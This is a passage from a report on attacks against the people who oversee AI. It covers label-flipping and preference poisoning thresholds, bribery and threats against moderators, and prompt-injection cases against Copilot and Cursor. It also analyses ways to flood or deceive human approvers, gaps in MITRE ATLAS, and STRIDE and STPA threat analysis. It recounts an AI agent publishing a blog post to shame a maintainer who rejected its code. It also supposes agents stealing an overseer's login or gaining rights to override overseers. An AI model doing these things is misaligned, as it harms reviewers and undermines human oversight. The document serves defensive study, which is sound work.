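Rando and Tramèr thought that corrupting 5% of the labels might be impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on the size of the workforce. If 20 people share the work equally, the attacker needs one of them to reach 5%, but with 1,000 people the attacker would need 50. The experiment also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both stages of training used the attacker's prompts.

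Later experiments found that smaller shares of corrupted data were enough in some settings. *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 research in which 0.5% of poisoned data planted a backdoor through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also cites an attack that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a dataset may need many of them.

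These results are compatible, because the share depends on the attacker's aim, the training method and what the attacker can change. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied a labeller who can give false labels but can't alter the questions or answers, which they consider the most realistic case. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer, and calculated how many of those flips were unnecessary.

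On a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons, the attack used 20% to 30% fewer flipped labels and still lengthened the answers, though by less than before. It used 8% to 13% fewer on a dataset of 74,000 comparisons, and no fewer on a dataset of under 4,000. When comparisons greatly outnumber the features a reward model uses, many different sets of false labels produce the same model, so the attacker can look for a small set. But Kusaka and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the whole labelled dataset, which an ordinary labeller would not have.

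In all three sets of experiments (Wu, Rando and Tramèr, and Kusaka and colleagues), the researchers edited existing datasets and trained models far smaller than today's best, so none of their thresholds is a safe limit for a current system. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that attackers can also corrupt preferences collected during training, which may be a problem for companies that learn from live feedback. Rando and Tramèr point out that if a developer feeds chat users' ratings straight into training, millions of untrusted people become labellers.

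### Reported attacks on labellers and reviewers

Few attacks on labellers or moderators themselves are on the public record. One detailed account comes from a lawsuit that 185 moderators in Kenya brought against Meta, Sama and Majorel in 2023. According to Reuters, moderators who handled Ethiopian posts said the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group, had threatened them for removing its videos. One said he received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses.

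The moderators said Sama first accused them of inventing the threats. It later agreed to investigate and sent one moderator, whom the rebels had publicly identified, to a safehouse. Sama told Reuters it could not comment, and neither Meta nor the rebels responded. The evidence consists of court filings by people in a dispute with the companies, so it is weaker than a court's finding. The case is good evidence that moderators can face threats over their decisions, but Reuters does not report that any moderator left a video up out of fear.

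#### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

The best-documented bribery case is a close parallel that involved customer support staff rather than labellers or moderators. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support staff outside the United States to copy customer records. The criminals demanded $20 million, which Coinbase refused to pay. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme* reports that the scheme affected 69,461 people and cost Coinbase $355 million over two quarters.

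Some of the staff worked for the contractor TaskUs. TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that it had identified two people who illegally accessed the data, and that it believed the same criminal campaign had reached other Coinbase contractors. Support agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the technology writer Molly White.

The criminals paid these workers to steal data, whereas a bribed moderator would have to make a wrong decision. But many moderators are vulnerable for the same reasons: they are poorly paid, they work for an outside employer, and their access is worth far more to a criminal than their wages.

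#### Pressure on software maintainers

The attack on XZ Utils, a free data-compression library, combined infiltration with pressure. Lasse Collin maintained the library and decided whether to accept other people's code. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending useful improvements in 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that in May and June 2022 other accounts complained about slow progress, and one called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

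By December 2022, Jia Tan could apparently add code without Collin's help. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first backdoor code to January 2024. Two versions of the library containing it came out before Linux distributors began withdrawing them in late March. The attack is confirmed, but the sources don't establish who was behind the complaining accounts. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* notes that Collin described the project as an unpaid hobby. The attack involved no AI, but an overworked reviewer of AI output could be vulnerable to the same tactic.

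In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a small code change from an AI agent because the project required contributions to come from people. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the post was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

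The attack is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Shambaugh found that the agent had published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular activity, and took this as good evidence that it was running autonomously. He acknowledged that somebody could still have instructed it to retaliate. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a social experiment, apologised, and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. Whether or not this anonymous account is true, reviewers who reject an AI's work can now face a personal attack that takes the attacker very little effort.

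#### Whether these attacks are rare

Poor reporting could explain much of the shortage of direct cases. The threats in Kenya became public through an employment dispute. TaskUs dismissed staff in January 2025, but Coinbase announced the theft only in May, after the criminals had demanded money. Cases of labellers selling false answers may be even less likely to become public, because they involve no stolen records or ransom demand.

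Even widespread labelling errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release. A few hundred deliberate errors would be much harder to find.

Attacks on labellers may also be uncommon because they take a lot of work. The attacker may need hundreds or thousands of false labels and then has to wait for a company to train and release a model. Moderators seem more likely targets, because a restored video can reach an audience the same day.

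### Protecting the judgements

Hidden items with known answers catch careless workers and some dishonest ones. But *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research showing that workers can get past these checks by colluding. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers learn to recognise the items when there are only a few.

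The hidden test items also have to cover the subject the attacker cares about, because items on other subjects would reveal nothing. An honest labeller who is right 90% of the time would fail three such items in a row only once in 1,000 attempts, so three on the right subject could expose someone who always lies about it. But a company can't write test items for a trigger it doesn't know about.

Trusted staff can also check a sample of ordinary items. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proved that a small number of trusted judgements can be enough to pick out items close to the best in quality, even if most raters are unreliable and collude, as long as some share of them are reliable. Wu found that statistical tests could detect when 10% of labels were wrong, but these tests required training several models. Simpler tests needed a model known to be clean for comparison.

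Random assignment stops colluders from choosing their items. If 2 of 100 labellers collude and the system picks three people at random for each item, both colluders judge the same item about once in every 1,650 items. With 10 colluders, at least two judge the same item about 2.6% of the time. The company itself should control the assignment, since a corrupt manager at the contractor could otherwise send chosen items to the colluders.

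Limiting what each person can see and do means that an attacker needs more people or more knowledge. Rando and Tramèr simulated an attacker who both writes prompts and judges the answers, and they suggest giving these tasks to different people. Labellers also don't need to see the full dataset, and users don't need to know which moderator removed a post. But limiting access also removes context, so a moderator who sees only single posts may not recognise a coordinated campaign.

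Replacing labellers with AI models would remove the risk of bribery but not of manipulation. Wu tested 15 models as judges. When the experimenter calmly told them they had chosen the answer they had not chosen, nine almost always detected the mistake. But under explicit pressure, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time, across the 13 models with usable results for this comparison. Newer models may be more resistant, but a company would need to test that before relying on them.

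Better pay makes a bribe less tempting, although a rich attacker can offer more. For someone who earns $5,000 a year, a $2,500 bribe is six months' wages. Doubling the salary would cut that to three months, but criminals who hope to extort $20 million could double the bribe. Poor working conditions can also erode motivation and attention, according to Ditz and colleagues. *Rater State Bias* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may systematically change which answers people prefer.

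Workers also need a safe way to report threats and offers of money. In the Kenyan case, one moderator said his supervisor at the contractor dismissed his concerns. A direct channel to the platform would let workers bypass such a supervisor. The platform could then move the worker to other cases, have someone elsewhere recheck the worker's recent decisions, and arrange protection while it investigates. If it treats the report as misconduct from the start, other workers will keep quiet.

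Awareness training is a common response to deception, but the evidence for it is disappointing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues reported an eight-month trial in which UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. The hospital system randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when they clicked on a bad link, or to a control group that saw only an error page.

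Trained employees clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than the control group. The wording of the email made a much larger difference. In the control group, fewer than 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how often they clicked.

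One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half the sessions lasted under 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A labelling company could reasonably keep a short interactive course, but it shouldn't count on one to protect its workers' accounts. Login keys that work only on the genuine site would stop an attacker from collecting a usable password even when a worker clicks. They wouldn't help against bribes or threats, because the worker already knows something is wrong.

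## What AI threat catalogues say about attacks on people

Security teams can use threat catalogues as checklists to decide which attacks to test for. If a catalogue leaves out attacks on overseers, a team could work through the whole list without learning whether an attacker could flood, mislead or bribe its reviewers. The main AI catalogues include attacks on people, but cover them unevenly. The largest has more entries on bypassing a reviewer than on making the reviewer's judgement fail.

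### Counting the entries in ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, still revises *ATLAS* (2020). Release 2026.07 has 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies.

The number of entries that concern overseers depends on the counting rule. Under a strict rule, an entry counts only if its description mentions a person reviewing, checking or approving something and describes how the attack weakens or avoids that step. Eight entries qualify, fewer than 5% of the total.

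| ATLAS entry | What happens to the person's check | Year added |
|---|---|---|
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | The attacker overloads it | 2021 |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | The agent may act by a route that avoids it | 2023 |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | The attacker hides instructions from it | 2025 |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | The attacker turns it off | 2025 |
| Deploy AI Agent | The attacker turns it off | 2026 |
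| Escape to Host | The attacker turns it off | 2026 |
| AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | A credible track record gets a bad component through it | 2026 |
| Definition and Instructions (of a poisoned agent tool) | The attacker hides instructions from it | 2026 |

In half of these entries, the attacker keeps the person from deciding by disabling the request or avoiding triggering it. In three others, something harmful gets past a person who is still checking. Only the chaff entry describes an attack on the reviewer's capacity to do the job.

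A looser rule would also count attacks that mislead an AI system's users, make them distrust it or keep them from noticing what it is doing. This would add about a dozen entries, such as edits to a user's chat history. Neither rule counts ordinary phishing. Other readers might classify the entries differently, so the totals matter less than the kinds of attack.

### Flooding and loss of trust

The chaff entry, AML.T0046, covers two attacks. An attacker can feed an AI system junk data that causes extra detections, which analysts have to review and correct. An attacker can also make an AI agent produce many minor events, or many actions that need human approval.

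This is a fair description of flooding, but the only harm MITRE mentions is wasted time. It is worse if an overloaded reviewer approves something harmful, misses a real alarm or turns the check off. A manager who read only this entry might treat flooding as only a staffing cost.

The entry *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes an attacker who degrades a model's performance until people lose confidence in it. The victim then spends time and money on repairs and does by hand the work it had meant to automate. In the related entry *Erode Dataset Integrity*, users lose trust in a dataset and waste resources correcting it. Neither entry mentions that people may also start to ignore correct warnings.

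MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue that matches defences to attacks by the files, accounts and other "artifacts" each attack touches. MITRE has not yet defined any artifacts for the chaff entry and invites readers to contribute some, so a defender who looks up flooding there will find the definition again but no countermeasures. The entry may just be unfinished, but it is also hard to see which file or account would represent a reviewer's attention.

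### Misplaced trust, phishing and false labels

ATLAS covers misplaced trust better. In *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, an attacker makes parts of a language model's answer look trustworthy so that users follow it or fail to notice an intrusion. A sub-technique covers citations, which may be wrong, may be invented, or may correctly refer to material the attacker supplied. Correct citations to the attacker's material are the hardest to catch, because a careful person who opens the source will find that it supports the answer.

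A MITRE case study describes how the security company Zenity tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. Copilot is an AI assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. The testers sent an email that caused it to give their own bank details to a user who was looking up a supplier's, along with a false reference that made the answer look reliable. In a real attack, that user would be the last check before the money was sent. MITRE says the false reference makes a transfer more likely, but doesn't measure how often people would be fooled.

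None of these entries covers the slower attack in which an AI system gives good advice until its overseers stop checking. ATLAS has a close equivalent for software, *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, in which an attacker publishes a sound component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. MITRE notes that people often examine a component most closely when they first consider it. The same could be true of an AI adviser, but no entry applies the idea to advice.

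The entries on phishing, impersonation and user execution (relying on a person to open or run something harmful) are about deceiving people in general. They would cover an attacker who emails a moderator or a labeller, but they don't distinguish overseers from other staff. Two entries from June 2026, on stolen session cookies (the small files that keep someone logged in), are more specific and mention operators and support agents among the possible victims. An attacker with an operator's session may be able to act with that person's permissions, which could include approving requests.

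In a related case study, researchers at Cybernews showed that a poisoned chat with Lenovo's customer service chatbot could expose a support agent's session when the agent took over and opened the transcript. Handing a difficult case to a human is a common safety measure, but here it made the attack possible. The attack exploited the agent's browser, so better judgement by the agent would not have prevented it.

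MITRE's catalogue mentions labellers only in connection with the data they produce. One entry notes that an attacker can poison a private dataset by changing the labels that an outside service produces, but it doesn't explain how. Stealing a password and bribing a worker would have the same effect on the data but need different defences. No entry describes paying or threatening an overseer.

### Human approval as a defence

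People appear more prominently among the defences. Mitigation AML.M0029, *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions*, advises organisations to have a person approve an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Another AI may help, but a person should make the final decision. Three other mitigations, on guardrails, guidelines and untrusted data, also recommend human approval for risky actions.

In M0029, MITRE sensibly recommends light oversight of minor, repetitive tasks and approval by several people from different organisations when the consequences are serious. The first reduces the number of requests, and the second forces an attacker to corrupt more than one person. But the description presents extra approvals only as an operating cost and doesn't mention that someone might attack the approver. The chaff entry describes what is in effect an attack on this defence, yet neither description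 refers to the other.

MITRE advises organisations to keep testing two software defences, guardrails and guidelines, against attack and to update them as attackers adapt, but it gives no such advice in M0029. Its entry on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, lists nine common strategies and describes automated methods, while its chaff entry is only three sentences long.

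In one case study, security researchers planted instructions on a web page that led the coding tool Cursor to propose a harmful command. Cursor asked for the user's approval before running it, which MITRE observes could mitigate the attack. This only works if the user refuses, and in Anthropic's coding study most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

The recommended defences could help an attacker flood a reviewer with confirmation requests. One suggestion for handling untrusted data is to require user confirmation once the data reaches the model. If an agent answers 40 outside emails a day and asks for confirmation before each reply, anyone who sends it 60 more emails that day can raise the number of requests to 100. A separate mitigation from July 2026 would limit an agent's retries, tool calls, parallel tasks and spending, but not the number of requests it sends to a person.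 Adding that limit would be an easy improvement.

### Other catalogues

ATLAS takes much of its structure from ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on computer systems. ATT&CK's version for industrial control systems has more about operators. *Manipulation of View* covers false information shown to operators, as in the Stuxnet attack. *Alarm Suppression* covers attacks that keep alarms from reaching operators, and *Modify Alarm Settings* covers changes to the conditions that trigger an alarm.

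ATLAS has no entry that deals quite as directly with an attacker who leaves the model alone and suppresses its correct warning before it reaches the screen. Its entry on evading a model covers an attacker who makes a detector miss something, and its chat history entry covers a falsified record of a conversation. The industrial catalogue describes the suppressed warning well, but a hospital that uses AI to rank head scans has little reason to consult a catalogue written for factories and power stations.

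The version of ATT&CK for ordinary computer networks includes *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation*, the technique that worked against Uber. The chaff entry in ATLAS describes a similar attack, but it is not among the 37 of 178 ATLAS entries that reference an ATT&CK counterpart.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, comes closest to naming the problem. Its lists of threats to AI agents include two attacks on human judgement: overwhelming the people who review an agent's actions, and *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation*, in which an attacker uses a person's trust in an agent to influence what the person does. Because the lists deal with agents, readers interested in attacks on radiologists or labellers are less likely to look there.

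The US standards agency NIST takes a different approach in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they affect and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Control over training labels is one of the capabilities, and it is classified the same way whether the attacker bribed a labeller or broke into a database. This is reasonable in a study of learning algorithms but doesn't help someone who manages labellers.

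### Why the catalogues have this gap

The NIST taxonomy may have no natural place for attacks on the people around a model because it largely follows the model's life cycle, from collecting data to deployment. That explanation doesn't fit ATLAS, which arranges its techniques by what an attacker is trying to achieve. Fourteen of its 16 headings, such as gaining access and stealing data, have counterparts in ATT&CK, and an attack on a reviewer could fit under several of them.

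MITRE assigns the ATLAS mitigations to life-cycle stages, and these assignments may have some effect. It lists human approval only under deployment, but lists logging and security testing also under the later monitoring and maintenance stage. Human approval needs monitoring too, because a reviewer can become tired or too trusting long after deployment.

MITRE's catalogue includes attacks that it does not rate as demonstrated. It rates the maturity of each entry as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", and the chaff entry, which has been in the catalogue since 2021, is one of 18 rated "Feasible". The ratings are an imperfect guide to what has happened in practice. MITRE also rates phishing with deepfakes (fake audio or video made by AI) as "Feasible", although that entry's references include a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

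Of the 68 case studies in the catalogue, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises, mostly by security researchers, so an attack does not have to be criminal to be included. Mirsky and colleagues' work on tampered CT scans seems to qualify, but it is not in the catalogue. None of the case summaries describes an attacker who floods, bribes or threatens a reviewer. Perhaps nobody has proposed such a case. If so, a well-documented exercise might be enough to fill the gap.

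AI threat catalogues leave some attacks on people to other catalogues. In ATLAS, the entries on phishing and impersonation refer to ATT&CK, which covers social engineering in general. This avoids repetition, but it works only if some catalogue covers each attack. There is no such reference for flooding an agent's approver with requests. Whether a labeller can be bribed may be a matter for personnel security, which is not the main subject of any of these catalogues.

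The best-supported explanation is that cataloguers see human reviewers mainly as a defence. Four ATLAS mitigations rely on human approval, while only one technique describes wearing the approver down. But a catalogue can list something as a defence and also describe attacks on it. ATLAS recommends guardrails and explains at length how attackers defeat them, and it could do the same for human approval.

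### How much research there is to draw on

AI threat catalogues may include little about attacks on people because researchers have published little about them. Fan and colleagues report a figure of 9 papers in 9,275, but its meaning depends on how they arrived at it. They started with security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They searched the titles and abstracts of the papers from 2021 to 2025 for 15 terms related to people, which left 5,719 papers.

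Next, they compared the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, using a measure of similarity in meaning, and checked the results by hand. Nine papers remained. Four concerned trust in AI systems, three ethical and social implications, and two human perception. None fell under usability, the effect on decision-making, or systems with a human in the loop.

The count covers only papers on the starting list, which would not normally include studies of phishing, alarm fatigue or automation bias, even if they might help someone protect reviewers. It therefore measures how rarely one branch of AI security deals with people, not how much is known about attacks on them. The last year was also incomplete, with 646 papers compared with 2,717 the year before.

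The method could also have missed relevant papers. About 62% of the list passed the keyword search, so the search terms were broad. Nearly all the narrowing happened in the later steps, which depend on the descriptions the researchers wrote and on their judgement. But the conclusion would hold even if they had overlooked nine relevant papers for every one they found, because the total would then be 90, still less than 1% of the list.

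Fan and colleagues also criticise the few studies that include people. Most test separately whether an altered input fools a person and whether it fools an AI, which leaves out the effect of the AI's earlier answers on the person's decision. A cataloguer who relied on such studies would learn about deceptive images but not about an attacker who waits until a reviewer trusts the system.

The shortage of research probably explains part of the gap in ATLAS, since so many of its case studies come from researchers. It does less to explain why the catalogues don't cover how people fail, because much of the relevant evidence already exists in fields that AI security researchers may not read. Parasuraman and Manzey had reviewed decades of experiments on complacency by 2010, and hospitals have studied alarm fatigue for years.

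### How much of the criticism survives

No single list of AI threats can cover every attack, and an attempt to do so would be too long to use. A company can instead combine ATLAS with ATT&CK for social engineering and with OWASP's lists for agents. Together, these cover flooding, misplaced trust, phishing and false displays, which is a good answer to the charge that the catalogues ignore people.

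Recent releases have also narrowed the gap. Of the 178 entries in ATLAS, 33 date from 2026. Four of these meet the strict rule, as do four of the older entries. That is about 12% of the new entries and 3% of the older ones, though the numbers are small. In July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. MITRE advises testers to include human workflows, points where people make decisions, and the role of human oversight. A team that follows this advice would have to test its reviewers as well as its model.

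The strongest form of the charge is therefore wrong. But the four 2026 entries that meet the strict rule all concern hiding something from a reviewer, gaining the reviewer's trust in a bad component, or turning off the check. ATLAS still has only one entry on wearing a reviewer down, and that entry omits the most serious consequence. It has none on exploiting the trust an AI system has earned through good advice, and none on bribing or threatening the people who label data or review outputs. It still recommends human approval as a defence without warning that attackers may target the approver.

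Combining the lists also takes knowledge that a small security team may lack. For AI-assisted scan reading, the team would have to know that the industrial version of ATT&CK has the best entries on suppressed alarms, and that the technique used against Uber resembles flooding an agent's user with approval requests. Even then, the combined list would not show which wrong decisions would hurt a patient. The same entry could cover an approval request that wastes a minute and one that leaves a brain bleed undiagnosed.

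## Hazard analysis methods that include attacks on people

Defenders can find attacks that no catalogue lists yet by starting from their own system and working out whom an attacker could target and what harm would follow. Engineers already have methods for this, but most were designed for attacks on computers or for honest human mistakes, so analysts have to adapt them to cover attacks on people.

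### A threat model of human oversight

Ditz and colleagues treated human oversight as a computer application and analysed it with threat modelling, a standard security method. The analyst starts from a description of the system, maps it, lists what needs protection, looks for threats, chooses defences and checks the result for gaps. The output lists each threat, the parts of the system it affects, the assets at risk and the recommended defences.

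The map is a data flow diagram, which shows who sends information to whom. The AI system sends data about its operation to the overseers, who can correct it or shut it down. The overseers pass the data to software that helps them interpret it. Users can report problems directly to the overseers. The overseers' superiors send them instructions and receive their reports, and an external advisory board provides guidelines.

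A privilege boundary lies between two parties with different rights. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene among these rights, so an overseer who can shut down an AI system has higher privileges than the system. The five boundaries in their diagram separate users from the AI system and from the overseers, and overseers from the AI system, their superiors and the advisory board. An attacker who crosses a boundary gains new rights, so security analysts examine boundaries closely. The diagram has no boundary between the overseers and their own software. But overseers act on what that software shows them, so an analyst who looked only at boundaries might overlook a false display.

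The model has seven abstract assets. Three are confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are standard in computer security. Ditz and colleagues added the four requirements of effective oversight: knowledge, power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. This addition is the most useful part of the model because it makes a reviewer's judgement something the security team has to protect.

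To find threats, they used STRIDE, a list of six threat classes that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999.

| Threat class | Example of an attack on oversight | Main assets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | An attacker steals an overseer's login and acts in their name | Self-control, confidentiality |
| Tampering (changing data or behaviour) | An attacker poisons training data, so the AI no longer behaves as its overseers expect | Knowledge, integrity |
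| Repudiation (forbidden operations that nobody can trace) | An attacker bribes or threatens an overseer, who hides the result by editing the logs | Fitting intentions after a bribe, self-control after a threat |
| Information disclosure | An attacker intercepts data passing between the AI system and its overseers | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | An attacker cuts the network between a remote overseer and the AI system | Availability, power to intervene |
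| Elevation of privilege | A manipulated AI system gains enough rights to override its overseers | Power to intervene |

Ditz and colleagues also consider an attack in which an AI agent steals an overseer's login and uses it to bypass oversight. They recommend countering bribery and coercion with training, conflict-of-interest rules and a secure way to report pressure.

Ditz and colleagues illustrate the model with an eye clinic that uses AI to read retinal scans. A patient could wear contact lenses designed to make the AI misread the scan, or plug a malicious device into the doctor's computer when left alone in the room. They also noticed a problem that can occur without an attacker. The clinic's doctors both use the AI and oversee it, so a doctor who reports one of its errors may have to admit to making the same mistake. They recommend several layers of oversight so that nobody is the only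 judge of their own work.

### Where the six classes fall short

Ditz and colleagues list only the AI system and the oversight software as affected by denial of service, not the overseers, although a flood of alarms seems to belong in that category. The defences they recommend monitor and filter network traffic. In the queue example, ten extra items an hour were enough to overwhelm a reviewer, which is too few for network monitoring to detect. The paper mentions fatigue as a threat to self-control in its background section but leaves it out of the threat analysis. An analyst could easily fix this by adding the overseer to the affected parts and self-control to the assets at risk.

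Over-reliance is harder to place in STRIDE's six classes. Corrupting the AI's advice is tampering, but the attack works because the overseer has stopped checking that advice, perhaps after months of good advice that nobody had tampered with. STRIDE classifies what an attacker does to a system, whereas this weakness develops through normal use. An analyst could record it as a loss of knowledge, but nothing in the six classes prompts them to look for it. The training that Ditz and colleagues recommend is aimed at social engineering, coercion and bribery.

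False displays fit better because the tampering class covers both the overseers' software and every data flow in the diagram, and knowledge is among the assets at risk. But the paper's tampering examples concern a manipulated AI system, so an analyst has to think of false displays without help.

Bribery fits awkwardly under repudiation. A bribed moderator who restores a banned video may be using an ordinary permission, and the log will correctly record the decision. Better logs would show who made the decision but not the bribe. The platform would have to recheck a sample of decisions to find that out.

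Ditz and colleagues describe their list as a starting point and advise analysts to add the details of their own system. They also recommend estimating how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do. They did not test the model on a working system or against past incidents, so it is unclear how many real attacks it would help analysts find.

### STPA in four steps

STPA starts from the harm and works back to its causes. The input is a description of the system and the losses its owners want to prevent. The output is a set of scenarios that could lead to those losses, from which designers derive safety requirements. Take a security analyst who uses AI-generated alarms to decide whether to isolate a device from the network:

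1. The team names the losses and hazards. One loss is the theft of customer records. The hazard is that a device under an intruder's control can reach those records.
2. The team draws the control structure. The security analyst is a controller, isolating a device is a control action, the network is the controlled process, and alarms are feedback.
3. The team looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that someone gives, withholds, mistimes or wrongly prolongs so that a hazard results.
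4. The team works out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen or why a safe command might fail.

In this example, the analyst could leave an infected device connected, isolate it only after the intruder has copied the records, or reconnect it before anyone has removed the intruder's software. Isolating a healthy device could also do harm, such as by shutting down an emergency phone line, so the team would need to add the loss of that service to its list of hazards.

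For the last step, Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly so that teams can check whether they have left gaps. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, explains its four classes of scenario. Applied to an infected device that stays connected, they are:

- The alarm is correct, but the security analyst doesn't act on it.
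- The security analyst gets no alarm, or a misleading one.
- The security analyst orders the isolation, but the order doesn't arrive as sent.
- The device receives the order but stays connected anyway.

Each class can include an attack. The security analyst might ignore a correct alarm because of a bribe or a flood of other alarms. An attacker could also suppress the alarm, block the order or give the device a second connection. The classes cover the whole loop between a controller and the thing it controls, so a team can see which part it hasn't considered. But the team can't use them to discover that somebody is missing from the diagram. If it leaves out the contractor who decides which alarms the security analyst sees, it will probably miss attacks on the contractor.

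The *STPA Handbook* includes security by having analysts consider how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose feedback and commands, or interfere with the controlled process. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake controller doesn't brake on landing because it receives no signal that the aircraft has touched down. A wet runway could cause this by letting the wheels slide without turning, and so could an adversary who fakes the wheel speed. Because the analysis starts from the missing signal, one defence may work against both causes.

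The handbook also warns that listing separate causes, such as a failed sensor or a loss of power, can hide how they combine. This applies to people too, so a useful scenario includes more than "the analyst is tired." For example, an attacker floods the queue near the end of a shift, the real alarm arrives among the others, and the next analyst assumes that somebody has already dealt with it. That much detail shows a designer several places to intervene.

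### STPA-Sec

William Young and Nancy Leveson adapted STPA for security as STPA-Sec. It keeps STPA's basic steps, but the team starts by identifying vulnerabilities instead of hazards, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020). A vulnerability here is a weakness in the whole system that can lead to a security loss. Yu and colleagues compare this approach to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

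This suits attacks on overseers because several kinds of attack can often exploit the same weakness. If one person can release a large payment alone, an attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive that person. Requiring a second approver with separate evidence makes all of these attacks harder, even if the team has thought of only one.

Yu and colleagues cite a study by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, who found that STPA-Sec gives little guidance on deliberate attacks, leaves out data exchanges that don't directly affect control, and handles confidentiality poorly. This could matter for reviewers such as the threatened moderators in Kenya. A control diagram might leave out a staff list because it is neither a command nor feedback, but a leak of that list could make threats possible.

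Torkildson, Li and Johnsen also found that STPA-Sec could miss essential security problems and recommended combining it with a threat model based on data flows. The oversight model by Ditz and colleagues is one candidate for that threat model. Yu and colleagues similarly built a data-flow version of STPA-Sec and tested it against the original on a Bluetooth car key. The data-flow version identified more information-related problems, and they recommend using it alongside other forms of STPA. They compared the two versions on only one system and did both analyses themselves.

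### Three questions about a human controller

Knowing that a security analyst might ignore an alarm is of little use without knowing why. Harrington describes four conditions that Leveson set for any successful controller: a goal, the ability to act, the ability to observe the system, and an adequate understanding of it. These roughly match the requirements for intentions, power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues set for overseers, but none clearly matches their requirement for self-control. A general model of controllers can leave out self-control because it also covers devices such as thermostats, but an analysis of people has to include it because people get tired and afraid.

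France (2017) extended STPA to explain why an unsafe action might have seemed appropriate to the person who took it. She applied the extension to four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, also used it to examine how the pilots of Air France 447 controlled the aircraft's pitch during stall recovery. The extension is based on three questions about mistakes, each of which a defender can turn into a question about attacks:

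| Question about a mistake | Question about an attack |
|---|---|
| How did the person choose the action? | Could someone change their goals, remove the safe option or leave too little time to choose it? |
| What did they believe about the system? | Which false belief would make the harmful action seem right? |
| How did they come to believe it? | Who could alter, hide or imitate the information behind that belief? |

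To answer the question about choice, the team considers the person's goals, the available options, and the effects of time pressure, fatigue and workload. A bribe adds a goal, a threat makes the safe option dangerous for the person, and a flood of requests leaves less time for each one. The team also considers whether the person acts from habit, by following a rule or by reasoning. Someone acting from habit may approve a harmful request that resembles a familiar one. Someone following a rule may have to accept a case that an attacker designed to comply with it, such as a hateful post that narrowly avoids breaking a platform's rules.

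*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the model that includes beliefs about the system's current state, how it behaves, and the environment around it. The security analyst might wrongly believe that the device is clean, that the AI would have raised an alarm if it weren't, or that the strange traffic belongs to a planned test. This method can account for over-reliance in a way that STRIDE can't, because "the AI would have warned me" is a belief about how the system behaves, and a person can form it without anyone tampering with anything.

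To find out how such a belief arose, the team looks at which information stands out, what the person expects to see and how much effort it takes to check. If an attacker suppresses an alarm, the security analyst has nothing to notice. If checking the original log means opening three other programs, the attacker can expect most people not to do it. Harrington's templates for finding scenarios include someone who is supposed to verify information but skips the step because errors are rare, and an attacker could wait for that to happen.

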